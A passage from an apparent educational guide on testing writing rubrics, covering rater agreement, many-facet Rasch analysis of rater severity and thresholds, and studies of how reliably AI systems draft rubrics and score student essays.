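Those raters were untrained, but Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied professionals. They were four of the most reliable raters for an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They scored 24 texts on four criteria, each with levels from 0 to 5, while thinking aloud.

The raters did well by the usual standards. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, and 89% of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring were about features mentioned in the scale. From those figures alone, one would conclude that the raters were matching texts to descriptors.

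In the transcripts of difficult texts, one rater read a short but competent answer and found that it fitted level 4 for task fulfilment. She thought it was too short for a 4, although the scale doesn't mention length. She looked for a reason to lower the cohesion score, couldn't find one, and instead lowered the presentation score from 4 to 3 because of a couple of spelling errors. Lumley calls this reason "a feeble pretext". The recorded score would look like a judgement about presentation, even though her objection was to the answer's length.

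Another task asked people to describe the house they would like to win in a competition. Some wrote instead about why they deserved to win it. One rater gave two such answers 1 for task fulfilment, the lowest score she used, because she judged them irrelevant. Another gave them a 2 and a 3, after comparing the second with the first. A third did not object to the relevance of either, and the fourth objected only to the second. All four had received training and written guidance on how to treat relevance.

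Lumley concluded that raters form a complex impression of a text and then use the scale's wording to explain and defend a score. He chose texts that had received surprising scores in the original test, so his sample contains more difficult cases than routine scoring would. Thinking aloud may also make raters justify themselves more than they otherwise would, and he acknowledges that nobody can be sure which influences a rater has relied on. His study is strong evidence that raters can score this way while agreeing well and constantly citing the scale, but it can't show how often they do.

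Asking raters to write a sentence explaining each score is a weak check on a rubric when they repeat the rubric's own words, because a rater can write "only partly supports the claim" under any score of 2. Teachers can learn more by having raters underline the evidence in the essay before they choose a level. The raters may already have a score in mind, but a colleague can see which evidence they counted.

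### Training and anchor papers

Several things make raters agree, including the rubric's wording and the raters' training. Lumley cites research by Weigle in which training made raters more reliable by improving their shared understanding of the scale's terms and levels. He thinks training also teaches raters how an institution wants them to turn their reactions into scores. For example, a group can learn that "partly supports" means "one good fact and one bad one" and apply that rule faithfully, even though no one could guess it from reading the rubric.

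Anchor papers can have the same effect. Suppose a school uses the row that runs from "slightly convincing" to "extremely convincing" and adds three sample essays for each level. Teachers could agree closely by comparing each new essay with the samples, even if the descriptors contributed nothing. Teachers at another school who used the row without the samples would then probably agree less.

High agreement in a trial is evidence for the combination of wording, samples, training and raters used. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss sensibly advise training raters before testing a rubric's validity only if everyone who later uses the rubric will get the same training. A department that plans to email the rubric to colleagues without explanation should test it on colleagues who have received only the email.

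Training has limits too. Rezaei and Lovorn cite a study in which superficial features of the writing still strongly influenced trained readers, and other research suggesting that the effects of training may fade. Stemler recommends that when two trained raters divide up the work, they both score about 30% of it. With 100 essays, one rater would score the first 35 alone, the other the last 35 alone, and both the 30 in between. They could then notice if their scoring was starting to diverge.

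Pressure to agree can also do harm. Stemler reports Linacre's warning that training raters until they are forced into consensus makes their scores less independent and may threaten validity. If one rater changes her scores whenever the other disapproves, her scores add no information beyond the other rater's. The two should record their scores before discussing them, and calculate agreement from those scores.

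### Agreement on an edited rubric

None of the formulas depends on who wrote the rubric. A teacher can fill in the same four-by-four table for a row she wrote, copied from a colleague, or edited from an AI draft. The formulas also work when one of the raters is an AI system, though agreement with a machine raises further questions.

She can't calculate any of them from the text, because every cell in the table is a count of essays that two people have read. Neither resemblance to a well-tested rubric nor a high rating for clarity supplies those counts. Stemler goes further and treats interrater reliability as a property of the testing situation, so researchers have to establish it again in each new study, even for an instrument with a good record.

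Reddy and Andrade describe a university that borrowed another university's rubric for master's students' literature reviews. Its raters consistently gave the same reviews higher scores than raters from the original university did. Green and Bowser, who ran the study, attributed the gap to the students, who were just starting their reviews, while the rubric was meant for students finishing theirs. The staff then modified the rubric. An AI-drafted rubric has no original university whose raters' scores can be compared, so a mismatch like this would be harder to notice.

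A trial of an edited evidence row needs the final wording, a set of essays with the names removed, and a second rater who took no part in the editing. That rater has to rely on the new wording alone, without knowing what the teacher who changed "partly supports" meant by it.

A teacher with one class rarely has 40 essays and a colleague with an afternoon free to score them. With 15 essays and the same proportions as in the example, the interval for kappa would run from about 0.07 to 0.78, which is too wide to be of much use. The table is still worth filling in because it shows where the raters disagree. If five of the six disagreements fall between levels 2 and 3, the two teachers can reread those five essays together.

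## Separating faults in the rubric from differences between raters

When two teachers disagree about five essays, the rubric's wording may be unclear, or one teacher may be stricter. They can often find out which by rereading the essays together. A testing programme with 18 raters and hundreds of essays can't do that, especially when each rater has read only a fraction of them. It can instead use many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical method that estimates from a single set of scores how good each essay is, how hard each criterion is, how strict each rater is and how far apart the levels are. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised the original model for test questions, and John Michael Linacre extended it to raters in 1989.

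### How the model works

The model predicts the odds that a rater will give a piece of work level *k* rather than the level below it, *k* − 1. It uses the natural logarithm of those odds, in units called logits:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

- *P*ₖ and *P*ₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of the two levels.
- *B* is the quality of the work.
- *D* is the difficulty of the criterion. It is high for a row in which most essays score low.
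- *C* is the severity of the rater. It is high for someone who gives lower scores than other raters to work of the same quality.
- *F*ₖ is the threshold for level *k*, which is how hard it is to get a *k* rather than a *k* − 1 after allowing for everything else. A row with four levels has three thresholds.

All four quantities are on one scale, so making the rater one logit stricter has the same effect on a score as making the essay one logit worse. Only the differences matter, so analysts usually set the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero.

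Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.2, the evidence row has a difficulty of 0.2, and the thresholds for levels 2, 3 and 4 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For a teacher of average severity (0), the log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 1.2 − 0.2 − 0 − 0 = 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are 2.5 (about 12 to 1), and those of a 4 rather than a 3 are −0.5 (about 0.6 to 1). Starting with a weight of 1 for level 1 and multiplying by each of the odds in turn gives weights of 1, 12.2, 33.1 and 20.1. Dividing each weight by their total gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column repeats the calculation for a teacher who is one logit stricter.

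| Level | Average teacher | Strict teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% |

If the student needs a 3 to skip a remedial lesson, her chance is 80% with the average teacher and 50% with the strict one.

In practice, the software starts with the scores and finds the values of *B*, *D*, *C* and *F* that best reproduce them. It can distinguish a strict rater from a badly worded level because a strict rater gives low scores in every row, while a badly worded level causes problems in one row for most raters.

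### Eighteen raters of German essays

Thomas Eckes demonstrates the method in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), using data from TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained specialists scored 307 essays, with at least two raters for each essay. They used four levels ("below 3", 3, 4 and 5) on three criteria: global impression, treatment of the task and use of language.

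The raters differed greatly in severity despite extensive training. Eckes estimates that the harshest would give an average essay 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23, more than a whole level higher.

Raters 13 and 16 looked excellent by the usual statistics. They gave 60% of their shared essays the same final level, the second-best result among 14 pairs, and their scores correlated at 0.84. They were also the two harshest raters. One student whose essay they both scored averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. Adjusting for severity raised the average to 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

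The adjustment would have changed the final level of 53 students, about one in six. Some of these changes could themselves be mistakes, although Eckes presents them as preventing misclassification. Most students had only six scores, three from each of two raters, so the estimates of their proficiency are rough. One student whom the adjustment would have moved up to level 5 had an estimated proficiency 0.36 logits above the boundary, with a standard error of 0.83.

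Severity in this model is also relative to the group. If all 18 raters were too harsh, or all of them overrated elegant prose, the average rater would still have a severity of zero. Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings when there is reason to suspect that the whole group shares a bias.

### What thresholds reveal about descriptors

For anyone revising a rubric, the thresholds are the most useful part of the results. These are the figures for the TestDaF scale, with the three criteria taken together:

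| Level | Share of scores | Average proficiency of students given this level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 11% | −4.13 | – |
| 3 | 30% | −1.19 | −3.60 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.60 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 19% | 4.29 | 3.70 |

This scale worked well. Raters used every level, and students who got higher levels were more proficient on average. Each threshold is more than three logits above the one below it. A student at the centre of level 3's range has about a 74% chance of getting a 3 from an average rater on an average criterion.

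Thresholds that are too close together leave a level with almost no range of its own. If the thresholds on either side of level 3 were only 0.4 logits apart, a student midway between them would have at most a 38% chance of getting a 3, and would more often get a 2 or a 4.

Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence row's thresholds are −1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so that the threshold for level 4 is lower than the one for level 3. Take an essay whose quality, after subtracting the row's difficulty and the rater's severity, is 0.75, halfway between those two thresholds. It has a 34% chance of a 2, a 29% chance of a 3 and a 34% chance of a 4. Level 3 is never the most likely score, whatever the essay's quality. Eckes treats disordered thresholds as a sign that a scale isn't working properly, though he notes that the model doesn't mathematically require them to be in order.

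Raters may rarely use a level even when its descriptor is clear. In the rewritten evidence row, a 3 is for essays that have evidence for every reason but fail to explain at least one link. If students who find evidence for every reason nearly always explain it too, there will be few 3s. There will also be few if raters can't agree on what counts as an explanation and settle for a 2 or a 4. The thresholds might look the same in both cases, so someone still has to read the essays. But the thresholds show which essays to read, and they could reveal a level that a generator invented to fill out a grid, such as the "partially addressed" objection.

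The simplest version of the model would miss many such faults because it estimates one set of thresholds for all the criteria. Averaging across four rows could hide a useless level 3 in the evidence row. To test descriptors, the analyst needs the partial credit version, which gives each criterion its own thresholds. When Eckes ran it on the TestDaF data, the three criteria had nearly identical thresholds, so pooling them had not hidden any important differences.

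Thresholds can also differ from rater to rater. A teacher might be average overall but unusually reluctant to give a 3, perhaps because a 3 means "Meets standard". *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026), a paper for AERA's annual meeting, extends the model to allow for this. In a simulation and in real data, differences in severity at particular boundaries changed the distribution of scores and who passed. If one teacher out of ten has an odd threshold for level 3, it makes more sense to talk to her than to rewrite the descriptor. If all ten have it, the descriptor is more likely to be the problem.

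Good thresholds don't show that raters followed the descriptors. Raters who scored essays by length could use all four levels in perfect order.

### Criteria that don't fit the rest

The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, and fit statistics show how far the scores on each criterion depart from that assumption. Eckes says analysts usually consider infit the more important fit statistic. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the actual and predicted scores, divided by the sum expected from chance under the model. For the strict teacher in the example, the predicted score is 2.5 and the expected squared gap is about 0.61. If she gives the essay a 4, the squared gap is 2.25. Enough gaps of this size will push infit well above its expected value of 1. Linacre considers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 useful, while other specialists prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. Infit for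 the TestDaF criteria ranged from 0.90 to 1.10.

A high misfit value for the mechanics row of an argument rubric might mean that raters disagree about what counts as an error. It might equally mean that some students argue well but spell badly. That would be a reason to report mechanics separately instead of adding it to the total, but it wouldn't be a fault in the wording. A row on answering objections could misfit because half the class missed the lesson on it. Deleting that row would improve the fit statistics, but the rubric would no longer cover part of the skill it is meant to assess.

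A low value means that a row's scores are unusually predictable from the rest of the data. One would expect this if the evidence and reasoning rows overlapped, but a halo effect could also cause it, so the analyst can't assume that the wording is the cause. Even ideal values only show that the criteria are consistent with each other.

The model also assumes that each rater is equally strict on every criterion, and the TestDaF raters weren't. Eckes checked all 54 combinations of rater and criterion and found that 10 departed noticeably from the model's prediction, when chance alone would produce about three. Some raters were harsh on one criterion and lenient on another. A single severity figure for each rater hides this, and he suggests addressing it in training.

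### How much data it takes

Eckes cites Linacre's rule of thumb that stable estimates need at least 30 scores for each element, such as a rater or a criterion, and at least 10 scores at each level. In the partial credit version, every level of every row needs its own 10 scores. If only 5% of essays get a 1 for evidence, the evidence row needs about 200 scores to include 10 at that level. Giving each rater separate thresholds as well requires far more scores. Four raters using four rows with four levels would need at least 640, and more if some levels were less common than others.

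Which essays each rater scores matters as much as how many. Suppose two teachers each score their own class, and the averages are 3.1 and 2.4. The second teacher may be stricter, or her class may be weaker, and no amount of further scoring within the two classes will show which. The model can compare raters only if shared essays connect them, directly or through other raters. In the TestDaF study, one rater rescored two essays from each of the other 17 to create these connections. Without those extra scores, the remaining raters would have fallen into three groups that couldn't be compared with one another.

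One teacher scoring one class has the same problem in its simplest form. If her severity and the quality of every essay both rose by 1, *B* − *C* would stay the same and the model would predict the same scores. Her scores therefore can't show whether she is a harsh teacher with a strong class or a lenient teacher with a weak one. She can still count how often she uses each level, but if she never gives a 3, she can't tell whether the fault lies with the descriptor or with her, because nobody else has used that descriptor. She also has too few scores, since a class of 30 gives her 30 in each row, and 10 scores at each of four levels would take 40.

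A department could manage this. Suppose four teachers with classes of 30 use the same assignment and rubric. Each scores her own class, and all four also score the same ten essays, chosen from across the classes. That adds 30 readings, or seven or eight per teacher, and gives 150 scores for each row of the rubric. The teachers could then compare their severity and get usable thresholds for any level that makes up at least 7% of the scores in its row. With only ten shared essays, small differences in severity would remain uncertain. Facets, Linacre's program for fitting the model, has a free student version that, according to Winsteps, works identically but limits the number of scores.

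When few essays have more than one rater, analysts can reduce the data they need by estimating fewer parameters. Xiao (2026) reports in *New Publication*, a summary of work with Patz and Wilson, that a partial credit model with fixed thresholds often did better in such cases than more complex many-facet models. Fixing the thresholds helps a programme that already trusts its levels, but not a school that wants to test new descriptors, because the school is trying to find out where the thresholds are.

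### Experts' ratings of rubrics written with ChatGPT

Aksu Dunya, Gülle and Demir (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of ChatGPT in rubric development*, used the many-facet model to compare rubrics written with and without ChatGPT. Thirty preservice English teachers each wrote one analytic rubric for writing alone and another with ChatGPT's help. Ten experts then rated the rubrics on qualities that included clarity, fairness, comprehensiveness and objectiveness. The rubrics written with ChatGPT scored significantly higher. The experts applied the criteria consistently but differed in severity, which the many-facet model can adjust for.

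*Modeling Rater Judgments on AI-Aided Rubrics*, a paper for AERA's April 2026 meeting, almost certainly reports the same data, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Both have ten expert raters and combine Rasch analysis with written reflections. The AERA paper has 60 rubrics, half of them AI-assisted, which is the number 30 people would produce by writing two each. It reports five rated qualities.

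Because each person wrote both rubrics, differences in ability between the writers can't explain the result. But in their abstract Aksu Dunya and colleagues don't give the size of the difference, the order in which participants wrote the two rubrics, the version of ChatGPT, or whether the experts knew which rubrics had involved it, any of which could change what the result means.

If every expert rated every rubric on all five qualities, there were 3,000 ratings, enough to make even a small difference statistically significant. If everyone wrote without ChatGPT first, the AI-assisted rubrics also benefited from practice. Experts who knew which rubrics were AI-assisted might have favoured them or marked them down, and even without labels they might have recognised ChatGPT's style. The AERA paper reports that the raters' behaviour, as well as perceived quality, differed substantially between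 the two kinds of rubric. If some experts were stricter with one kind than with the other, a single severity figure for each expert wouldn't correct for it.

### What the experts' ratings leave untested

The study applied the model to different things from those in a trial of a rubric.

| Part of the model | Trial of a rubric | Aksu Dunya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Student essays | Rubrics |
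| Criteria | The rubric's rows | Clarity, fairness and other qualities |
| Raters | Teachers using the rubric | Experts reading the rubric |
| Thresholds | Boundaries between the rubric's levels | Boundaries on the experts' rating scale |

The last row matters most for descriptors. If two thresholds in this study were out of order, the fault would lie in the scale the experts used to rate the rubrics. The analysis has no thresholds for the levels inside the 60 rubrics because it includes no scores of student work from those rubrics. The higher ratings are evidence that experts thought the AI-assisted rubrics were better written, but they can't show that two teachers using one of those rubrics would agree, or that its scores would represent writing ability.

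Experts can still spot a missing criterion or a level that contradicts the one next to it, but they could easily give a high clarity rating to the row that runs from "slightly convincing" to "extremely convincing".

The participants' comments may explain the higher ratings. They said ChatGPT helped them refine descriptors, generate ideas and make their language more precise, and an expert can see all of this in the rubric. They also complained that the content was generic and poorly aligned with their teaching goals. An expert who doesn't know what a class is learning may not notice either problem.

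The comparison group also limits the result. The participants were trainees, many of whom may have had little practice writing rubrics, so the study shows only that they produced better-rated rubrics with ChatGPT than alone. An experienced teacher might gain less, or lose something if a generic draft replaced criteria she had developed over years of marking. A good template or an hour with a colleague might also have helped the trainees as much. Because they used ChatGPT as an assistant, the ratings don't apply to a draft that a teacher accepts unchanged.

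A follow-up could reuse the same pairs of rubrics. Researchers could pick ten of the trainees and have three teachers use each of those trainees' 20 rubrics to score 20 essays, assigning the rubrics at random and giving the teachers some essays in common. That would take 1,200 readings. They could then compare agreement within each pair and check whether teachers applied the rubrics that the experts rated highest most consistently. With only 60 scores in each row of a rubric, they could estimate thresholds only for the levels that teachers used fairly often.

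## When an AI system also scores with the rubric

The 1,200 readings in that proposed trial would take three teachers weeks, but an AI system could finish them in an afternoon. Some tools, such as Colleague AI, already score student work with rubrics they drafted themselves.

High agreement can mean that one model gave the same scores twice, that two models gave the same scores, or that a model gave the same scores as people. A model can agree very closely with itself and poorly with people, so a figure for "AI reliability" means little unless readers know which kind of agreement it measures.

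### Five runs are not five raters

Bai and colleagues had their tool score each essay five times and calculated agreement as if the runs were five raters. They sensibly labelled the result as reliability within one model and reported agreement with human experts separately. Quadratic weighted kappa with the experts was 0.68 for the total score and ranged from 0.52 for content to 0.66 for language use.

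Averaging scores from five teachers cancels out some of their mistakes because the teachers have different habits, but five runs of one model mostly share the same biases. If the model scores plain prose too low, it will probably do so in every run, and the average will be too low as well.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that scoring an essay repeatedly helps little. Twelve models, including several versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models needed only one run to give a reproducible score, and the other three needed two. But the models' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points, and their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56.

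Leaving aside differences between the essays and between their topics, the variance in the scores had four parts:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Some models are stricter than others | 4,048 |
| A model scores a particular essay unusually high or low | 3,471 |
| A model is unusually strict on a particular topic | 245 |
| The same model's score changes from run to run | 1,877 |

Averaging more runs of a model shrinks the last part, which is about 19% of the total, but leaves the other 81% unchanged.

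The human scores came from online correction services, with one score per essay, so they may account for some of the disagreement. The differences in strictness are harder to attribute to the human scores. On a set of American essays, two trained raters differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the spread among the models was 15–33%.

An AI rater can also change from one term to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, which a school could easily mistake for a decline in its students' writing. Sunkavalli suggests rescoring a fixed set of essays after each update. Twenty essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

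### Several models can make the same mistake

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. If the errors of *k* raters have an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent raters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. With independent errors, that should have happened less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models were worth about 3.5. Neither study used student work. By the same formula, five runs of one model whose errors correlate at 0.9 are worth 1.09 raters.

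In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) included essays by English learners and used newer models. They gave the same criteria to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted scores. Weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between these models but only 0.18 between the models and the human scores. Between the human raters, it was 0.50. The human raters put 36% of the scores at the top two levels of the scale, while none of the four models put more than 4.2% there.

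Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria the models received. But a fifth model, Perplexity's Decider, was given the same level descriptions and matched the human scores 51.0% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other (51.4%). Nobody knows why it did so well. Missing conventions can't be the whole explanation unless the Decider learned them in training.

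A teacher learns something when two chatbots give an essay the same score, but much less than she would from a colleague who scored it independently.

### Models that score with their own criteria

Suppose an AI system drafts the argument rubric without a row for answering objections and then scores the class's essays with it. A colleague using the draft might point out that she was giving full marks to essays that ignored the other side. The system is less likely to flag the omission, because whatever led it to leave out objections when drafting may also affect its scoring. Vague wording could also go unnoticed, because a model might interpret "partly supports" the same way every time without anyone else being able to tell what that interpretation is.

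*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models write criteria and then use them to score texts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, all released in 2024. The texts were 50 machine-written pieces from each of four collections, so the results may not carry over to student essays.

To measure each model's consistency, they compared its scores with and without scored sample texts in the prompt. To measure agreement between models, they had the models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama, but only on two of the collections. To measure agreement with people, they used human-written criteria. The table gives the lowest and highest values.

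| Texts | Within a model, own criteria (correlation) | Between models, AI-written criteria (intraclass correlation) | With people, human-written criteria (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.62 to 0.95 | – | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.70 to 0.90 | – | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.25 to 0.71 | −0.02 to 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

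The problem is clearest in the biomedical summaries. Llama's scores with its own criteria correlated at 0.68 across the two prompts, but when several models applied Llama's criteria to these summaries, they hardly agreed. Siro and colleagues describe each model as having its own "evaluation dialect".

I don't think the AI-written criteria explain most of this, however. When the models applied human-written criteria to the biomedical summaries, the intraclass correlations between models were also low, at 0.10 to 0.31. The summaries seem to have been hard for these models to judge regardless of who wrote the criteria.

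Siro and colleagues also conclude that models apply their own criteria better than human-written ones, but their figures don't really support this. Averaged over the models and collections, the correlation within a model was 0.71 with its own criteria and 0.76 with human-written ones. The study can't show whether people would agree with a model's scores on its own criteria, because no people used those criteria.

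### Replacing human rubrics with generated ones

Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of rubric on real student answers in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*. They mainly wanted to build an efficient scorer for short answers, but two of their datasets came with human-written rubrics, so they had GPT-4o-mini write replacements. These datasets were ASAP-SAS, the English answers that Wang and colleagues also used, and ALICE-LP, a set of German science answers. On ALICE-LP, the scorer had to score answers to questions that weren't in its training data.

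GPT-4o-mini received more information than a classroom rubric generator usually does. Its prompt contained the question, the available reference answers and up to ten student answers from each score level.

Sun and colleagues then trained two small Llama models in four designs each, training every design once with each kind of rubric. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the scorer recognises answers at every level, including rare levels.

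| Dataset | Results with human-written rubrics | Change with generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS | 76.7 to 80.7 | Up by 0.1 to 0.8 in five cases, down by 0.2 to 2.5 in three |
| ALICE-LP | 62.3 to 66.5 | Down by 0.4 to 3.9 in seven cases, up by 3.3 in one |

The average loss on ALICE-LP was 1.6 points. Sun and colleagues ran each version with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The scorers had also learned from thousands of scored answers, which could make up for a poor rubric. In fact, on other datasets the detailed generated descriptors didn't always do better than bare labels such as "Partially correct". A person or an AI system with only the rubric might lose much more.

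Their explanation is that a model working from public data lacks the scoring conventions and teaching goals behind the original rubric, so its version can omit distinctions that matter. They illustrate this with a task that asked students to pose scientific questions about the colours and patterns of guppies. The human rubric gives 0 for no scientific question, 1 for one about variation between individuals or sexes, and 2 for two or more. The generated rubric instead describes the questions at level 1 as "often less precise and less in-depth" and requires a deep understanding of concepts such as genetic variation at level 2. A student who asked two simple, testable questions about differences between males and females would get a 2 under the human rubric and quite possibly a 1 under the generated one.

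For an ASAP-SAS question about repeating an acid rain experiment, GPT-4o-mini kept the human rubric's count of missing details and added examples, such as the amount of vinegar. This may partly explain why the generated rubrics did less damage on ASAP-SAS, though one question from each dataset isn't enough to establish that.

### How wording and examples affect AI scores

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) finds that agreement varied widely across studies and some studies reported only their best result. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A teacher controls only some of these factors, but she can change the wording.

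Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several changes using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Some of the essays were persuasive pieces by eighth-graders, and others were tenth-graders' responses to a text. The models scored them in three ways:

- all criteria in one request
- each criterion in a separate request, so that an early judgement couldn't influence later ones (the researchers call this influence confirmation bias, and it closely resembles a halo effect)
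- separate requests with added context about the task and three sample essays, one strong, one middling and one weak.

They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model and the humans put every pair of essays in the same order and −1 if they always put them in the opposite order. These are four of the 26 results:

| Criterion | Model | All at once | Separately | Separately, with context and examples |
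|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, persuasive essay | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice, persuasive essay | Llama 3.1 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Content, response to a text | GPT-4o | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| Content, response to a text | Llama 3.1 | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |

Context and examples raised GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria. But they significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five criteria for the persuasive essays, compared with separate requests alone. Separate requests alone improved Llama's agreement on 11 of the 13 criteria, while GPT-4o's agreement rose significantly on six and fell significantly on four. Advice about wording for AI scorers may therefore work for one model but not another.

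Sunkavalli found that separate requests also roughly halved the halo left in the scores of six cheaper models, an advantage that agreement with people doesn't measure. Using a different rater for each trait similarly weakened the correlations in the study by Lai and colleagues.

An AI system's scores are a poor test of a rubric's criteria if they hardly change when the criteria do, and one of Huynh and colleagues' results suggests this may happen. Human raters scored the persuasive essays with two rubrics, one holistic and one analytic. Raters using the holistic rubric had to ignore errors in spelling and grammar, while the analytic rubric had a criterion for them. The two sets of human scores agreed on the order of the essays at 0.59, while GPT-4o's two sets agreed at 0.75 or higher. Different people used each rubric, which explains some of the gap, but GPT-4o may also have applied much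 the same standard with both rubrics.

### Checklists and partly correct answers

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o and four instructors score handwritten answers to a physics exam problem about a stone thrown from a library roof. The first rubric rated six skills from 0 to 3 over the whole answer. These are the intraclass correlations for five of them:

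| Skill | Four instructors | Instructors and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising constant acceleration | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Converting between forms of a vector | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Extracting information from the problem | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Identifying the principles used | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Carrying out the mathematics | 0.41 | 0.51 |

For both the instructors and the model, agreement was higher on skills with clear evidence on the page than on skills that called for interpretation.

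The second rubric was a checklist that gave points for particular steps. The instructors' overall figure rose from 0.88 to 0.94 with this rubric. For middling answers it rose from 0.28 to 0.89, and adding GPT-4o's scores gave 0.77 to 0.90, depending on the model's randomness settings.

Tang and colleagues credit the rubric, but each round used a different set of ten answers, and only three in the first round counted as middling. The second set may have been easier to score. The figures describe the reliability of an average over five raters rather than directly measuring GPT-4o's agreement with the instructors, so four instructors who agree can keep them high even if GPT-4o is often wrong. The checklist also didn't help on every criterion. On its last problem-solving criterion, the instructors reached only 0.60, and adding GPT-4o lowered the figure to between 0.43 and 0.46.

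GPT-4o's scoring got worse when the prompt included a sample answer that had received full marks, and the figure for middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student's answer an average of 18 points out of 20. GPT-4o's average for that answer was nearly 20 without the sample and between 8.75 and 12.5 with it. Tang and colleagues think the perfect example made the model less likely to give partial credit. GPT-4o did benefit from the examples Huynh and colleagues used, possibly because they included strong, middling and weak answers.

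Examples can also make AI scores look better than they are. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), sample essays moved the AI scores closer to the human average, but the models still couldn't rank the essays in the same order as the human markers. The markers barely agreed on the order themselves (average rank correlation 0.054), so the models had almost no shared human ranking to match.

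### Does reliable AI scoring mean a good rubric?

An AI system could apply the quotation-counting row almost perfectly, but its scores would be as misleading as a teacher's. Similarly, Tang and colleagues cite research in which older essay-scoring programs matched trained raters about as well as the raters matched each other, yet some rewarded length and advanced vocabulary regardless of content.

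Precise rules don't always narrow what a rubric measures. In the physics problem, choosing the right equation and splitting the velocity into components are a large part of what the exam is meant to test, so a checklist of those steps leaves out little. Written argument is harder to divide into steps. The rewritten evidence row doesn't cover how strong the evidence is, and an AI system that applied it consistently would only make that omission easier to overlook.

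The guppy rubrics are a harder case. Someone could argue that the generated one is better because it rewards understanding, while the human one gives full marks for any two testable questions. The scorer may agree more closely with human scores when it uses the human rubric simply because people used that rubric to produce those scores. Closer agreement therefore wouldn't show which rubric the school should use. That choice depends on whether the lesson was about asking testable questions or understanding variation.

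Poor agreement doesn't prove that a rubric is bad either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the four models did badly with essay criteria on which human raters agreed moderately well.

A teacher can test her rubric more directly with two essays, one that follows the rules without showing much skill and one that shows the skill but breaks a rule. She decides which is better before looking at the rubric, then has the AI system score both several times. If the essay she judged worse scores higher every time, the scoring is reliable but the rubric probably needs another edit.

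## What teacher editing can and cannot correct

Companies that offer rubric generators leave the editing to teachers. Microsoft says a teacher must review and approve an AI-drafted rubric before students see it, and warns that its generator produces fluent text but can't evaluate accuracy. Instructure recommends reviewing and personalising a rubric before publishing it.

A teacher can easily correct some faults in a draft, such as vocabulary that is too hard for her class. She may not notice others, however carefully she reads, until two people have scored essays with the rubric.

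### What teachers thought of the drafts

In the summer of 2025, Riahi and colleagues ran workshops for 19 middle-school and 6 high-school teachers. The teachers first wrote a rubric by hand for a sample coding task. They then wrote a prompt using North Carolina's computer science standards, had MagicSchool generate a rubric, and compared the two. Finally, they ran a sample program and assessed it twice with the AI-drafted rubric, once with a chatbot's help and once without. These are some of their average ratings of the rubric and the tool:

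| Statement | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The differences between levels were clear | 4.13 |
| The rubric aligned well with the assignment's goals | 4.00 |
| The language suited the students' age or grade | 3.50 |
| The rubric was easy to modify for the classroom | 3.50 |
| The rubric would be fair to students with different learning needs | 3.13 |
| The tool made it easy to add, remove or revise criteria | 2.75 |

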